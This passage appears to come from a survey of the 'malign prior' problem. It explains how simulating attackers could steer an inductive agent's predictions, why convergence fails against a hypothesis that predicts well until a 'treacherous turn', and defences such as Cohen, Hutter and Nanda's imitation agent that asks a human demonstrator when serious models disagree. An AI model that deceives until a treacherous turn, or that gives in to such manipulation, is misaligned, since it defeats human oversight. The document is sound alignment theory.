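*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also places the agent inside its hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, and the agent predicts its own actions together with its observations. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, its predictions converge on the true probabilities, even when other agents are learning at the same time.

An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choices as evidence. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that models itself as separate from the world defects, but a self-predicting agent expects its twin to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

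The framework is designed for agents that have to predict one another, and its results don't rule out the attack. The prior still gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, including any whose inhabitants simulate the agent. Those inhabitants would have to reproduce the agent's actions as well as its observations, which is harder because the ideal agent uses a reflective oracle, but a civilisation with access to the same oracle could do it. Convergence doesn't protect the agent either, since a program can predict everything correctly until its treacherous turn.

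### Asking when leading hypotheses disagree

If the honest hypothesis still has some weight when the attackers deviate, its predictions will differ from theirs, and an agent could treat the disagreement as a reason to ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) constructs an agent that does this. It learns to imitate a person, the demonstrator, by weighing many models of how that person acts.

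The agent ranks the models by weight. It takes a model seriously if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any serious model assigns, and takes that action with that probability. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one serious model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the only other serious model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help the remaining 70% of the time. If an attacker's model predicts a disastrous action that the true model rules out, the lowest probability for that action is zero, so the agent won't take it.

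The guarantee has three parts. If $w$ is the true model's prior weight, the true model remains among the serious ones forever with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

Next, the agent asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions, then on average

$$\sum_t \theta_t^3\le \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

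The sum is finite, so $\theta_t$ must shrink towards zero, although the agent may never stop asking. Finally, as long as the true model stays among the serious ones, events that would be sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. This last result assumes that the environment responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it.

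Cohen and colleagues tested the agent on an invented travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The test used about half a million models and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left.

The theorems guarantee far less than this. In this example, if all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about $2\times10^{50}$, much more than the number of steps. The bound on unlikely events restricts nothing over the whole run unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event has more than $10^{19}$ zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ disappointing and suspect that better bounds exist. Their results also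 require that the true model is among the hypotheses and that $\alpha$ is chosen well, which means estimating an unknown weight.

Choosing $\alpha$ is much harder when the attackers' hypotheses have far more weight than the honest one. In the exchange with Kosoy, Christiano objected that confidence thresholds fail once attackers have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the thresholds work only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the attackers'. To take a model 30 bits behind seriously, the agent needs an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-9}$, which makes the factor $1/\alpha^3$ in the bound about $10^{27}$.

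A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* sketched a rule that needs fewer queries, for predicting single bits with deterministic hypotheses. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, that all malicious hypotheses together have at most $\varepsilon$, and that the harmless ones would be safe to follow on their own. The predictor discards every hypothesis with a weight below $\delta$. At each step, it adds up the original weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If all the survivors agree, or one side is ahead by more than $\varepsilon$, it outputs that side's bit. Otherwise, it queries for the correct bit.

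While the survivors' total weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, each question eliminates about half of it. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight $\delta$ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-200}$ and $\delta$ is $2^{-210}$, the attackers lead by 10 bits and about 1,200 questions are enough. If they lead by 100 bits, the rule may need $2^{100}$ questions, about $10^{30}$. Another participant thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was at least $2^{100}$.

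One of the creators of the imitation agent was more hopeful, because most models that start with more weight than the true one probably make wrong predictions early, so a few questions eliminate many of them. A few questions might also eliminate many malicious models if they choose the same good moment to attack. This would help less against attackers who spread their deviations over different moments.

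Asking also has to be possible and safe. If people want to predict what someone will conclude after a year in a sealed room, they would have to wait out the year to check the prediction, which defeats its purpose. A participant in the same discussion worried that many systems might stop and ask at the same moment, when waiting could be dangerous.

### Refusing to respond to threats

Attackers have no motive to target an agent that never gives in, so a commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a policy of refusal. To make this more precise, let $O$ be the agent's observations, $q$ the real world, and $q_M$ a world in which the simulator $M$ reproduces those observations to gain influence. The commenter called $M$ malign if

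$$p(q\mid O)<p(q_M\mid O)$$

If the agent's policy takes no account of $M$, then $M$ never runs the simulation and the probability of $q_M$ falls to zero.

The objection is that the agent has to choose this policy using beliefs that the prior has already shaped. Choosing the policy before any data arrive doesn't fully solve this problem, because the agent would still need the prior to decide which policies are good. People could build the refusal into the agent, but they would have to tell it which warnings to ignore. An agent that ignored every prediction of disaster would also fail to avoid real dangers, such as cliffs.

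The policy of refusal also has to deter almost all attackers. Suppose the attackers would lead by 100 bits against an agent that gives in, and refusal deters all but one in $2^{60}$ of them. The remaining attackers, who might be mistaken about the agent's policy or have some other reason to produce the same data, would still lead by 40 bits. The probability of $q_M$ reaches zero only if there are no such attackers.

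Another suggestion was to use causal decision theory, because an agent that follows it doesn't try to influence other universes. A commenter answered that the simulators can still influence the agent. If the agent believes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it has an ordinary causal reason to obey. Causal decision theory therefore wouldn't prevent the agent from giving in if the simulators had enough weight.

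### Whether the problem is minor

In the title of a 2022 post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal*, Charlie Steiner accepts Christiano's conclusion but denies that it matters much. A commenter on Wyeth's post gave one reason to take that view of real AI systems. The commenter thought the first superintelligent systems would probably reason with common-sense heuristics, as people do, instead of following a fixed prior, and would adopt a formal prior only after working through the possible attacks more thoroughly than people have. The commenter who supported cut-off induction was also fairly relaxed. They expected an agent built on it to keep working for some time with simple additions such as encrypted thoughts and pain sensors, but wouldn't have trusted it with the future of the universe.

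The review of Xu's post with the fable of the seven wizards argues, by contrast, that the attack would probably threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that models itself as a Cartesian agent. On this view, Solomonoff induction's unlimited computing power makes the argument easier to state, but also creates the illusion that only Solomonoff induction has the problem. Common sense might protect a system that is free to revise its prior, but not one whose designers have fixed a Cartesian prior.
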